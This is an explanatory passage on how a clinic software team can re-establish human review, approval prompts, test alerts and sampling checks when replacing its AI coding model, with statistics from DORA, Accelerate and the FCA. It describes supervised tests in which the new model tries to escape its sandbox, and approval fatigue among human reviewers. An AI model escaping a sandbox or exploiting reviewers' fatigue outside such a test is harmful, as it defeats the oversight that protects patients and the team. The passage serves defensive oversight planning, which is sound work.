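In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim found that approval by someone outside the team, such as a change approval board, was associated with slower delivery and slower recovery from failures, and had no correlation with the share of changes that failed. They concluded that it was worse than having no approval process. *Streamlining change approval*, from the software delivery research program DORA, adds that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in larger, riskier batches. It recommends review by a colleague, supported by automated tests, with extra attention for high-risk changes.

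The FCA found that boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none all year. Of nearly 68,000 major changes, 3.8% caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of changes overall. These figures don't show whether the boards were useful, because major changes are more complex, teams may bring only well-prepared ones, and nobody knows how many would have failed without a board. The findings in *Accelerate* are also correlations, and DORA observes that organizations often respond to failures by adding approvals. If unreliable organizations are more likely to create boards, a real benefit could be hard to detect.

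The consulting firm Forrester found in *The New Change Management* that effective change management was associated with better availability, but sending every change to a board was not. A board may be worth the time for a few risky decisions, such as giving a model access to patient records.

The FCA found that firms whose arrangements for governing changes were more than a year old had a lower proportion of incidents than firms with newer arrangements, which is a reason not to reset too often. People may follow rules better when the rules are stable, or firms with frequent incidents may keep rewriting their rules. In either case, a team should probably keep the same procedure for each switch and change only the habits that the procedure shows to be outdated.

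### The clinic team on replacement day

Suppose the clinic team has 60 days' notice. While the old model is still available, the developers run it and the new model on 100 recent tasks and read the 30 pairs of results that differ most. They use what they find to draw up the plan in the next table. A colleague who didn't argue for the switch then reviews the plan.

None of these steps has direct support from a study of teams that replaced a language model. The last column gives the best indirect support for each.

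| Habit | On the day | When the team relaxes it | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-approve running tests | Lapses | After a supervised attempt to escape the sandbox fails | Indirect: Anthropic's advice after its incidents |
| Auto-approve downloading libraries | Lapses | For a short list of known libraries | Reasoning only |
| Auto-approve reading logs | Stays, unless the logs contain patient data | After the team removes that data | Reasoning only |
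| Require approval for database work | Stays | Not because of a good first month | Reasoning only: mistakes are hard to undo |
| Alert on failed tests | Stays on at the old threshold | Not relaxed; recalculated after 100 changes | Arithmetic |
| Skim test files | Stops | After 59 files in a row without a fault | Indirect: search experiments and arithmetic |
| Give documentation one quick thumbs-up | Becomes a full read | After 19 documents in a row without a fault | Arithmetic |

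The team shouldn't rely for long on approving every test run by hand, since people in Anthropic's experiment refused less often as they saw more approval prompts. A better check, which Anthropic now recommends to its outside testers, is to have the new model itself try to get out of the sandbox, without internet access and under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. A failed attempt doesn't prove that the sandbox is secure, but a test with the old model would reveal even less.

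The alert threshold has to be recalculated for the new model. Suppose 10% of the old model's changes failed the tests, and the alert went off if more than 16 out of 100 changes failed in a week. Chance alone would set it off in about 2% of weeks. The successor's changes normally fail 4% of the time. If that rate tripled to 12%, the old alert would go off in only about 9% of weeks. An alert that went off at more than 8 failures would give about as many false alarms as before and would catch the same decline in 86% of weeks. The successor's first 100 changes give only a rough estimate of its normal failure rate, so the team should recalculate the threshold after a few hundred more.

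The number of files to read depends on what share of bad files the team can tolerate. If 5% of the successor's test files were bad, the chance of reading 59 without finding a bad one would be just under 5% (0.95⁵⁹). A limit of 2% would require reading 149 files. The team accepts a limit of 15% for documentation, where mistakes do less harm, so 19 files are enough. These figures assume that readers recognize every bad file. If they miss three in ten, they need to read 85 test files instead of 59.

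Reviewing 59 files at ten minutes each takes about ten hours. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research center, cites a study in which airport screeners detected less after only ten minutes when their workload was high. Developers may last longer because reading code is slower and more varied than screening bags, but they should still divide the files so that nobody reads all 59 in one sitting.

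If the reviewers find a bad file, they keep reading every test, try to fix the cause and restart the count. Once they resume skimming, they read a random tenth of the files in full. If 5% of the files have become bad, reviewers who receive 200 files a week have a 64% chance of noticing each week. They can also begin planting copies of the faults they found, because by then they know what the successor's mistakes look like.

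Altogether this might take three working days, including half a day on the sandbox. That is little time for a team that changes models once a year. A team that adopted every Claude upgrade Hua counted would spend about three days a month on it, and would soon be tempted to copy the previous month's results. It would probably do better to skip some upgrades.
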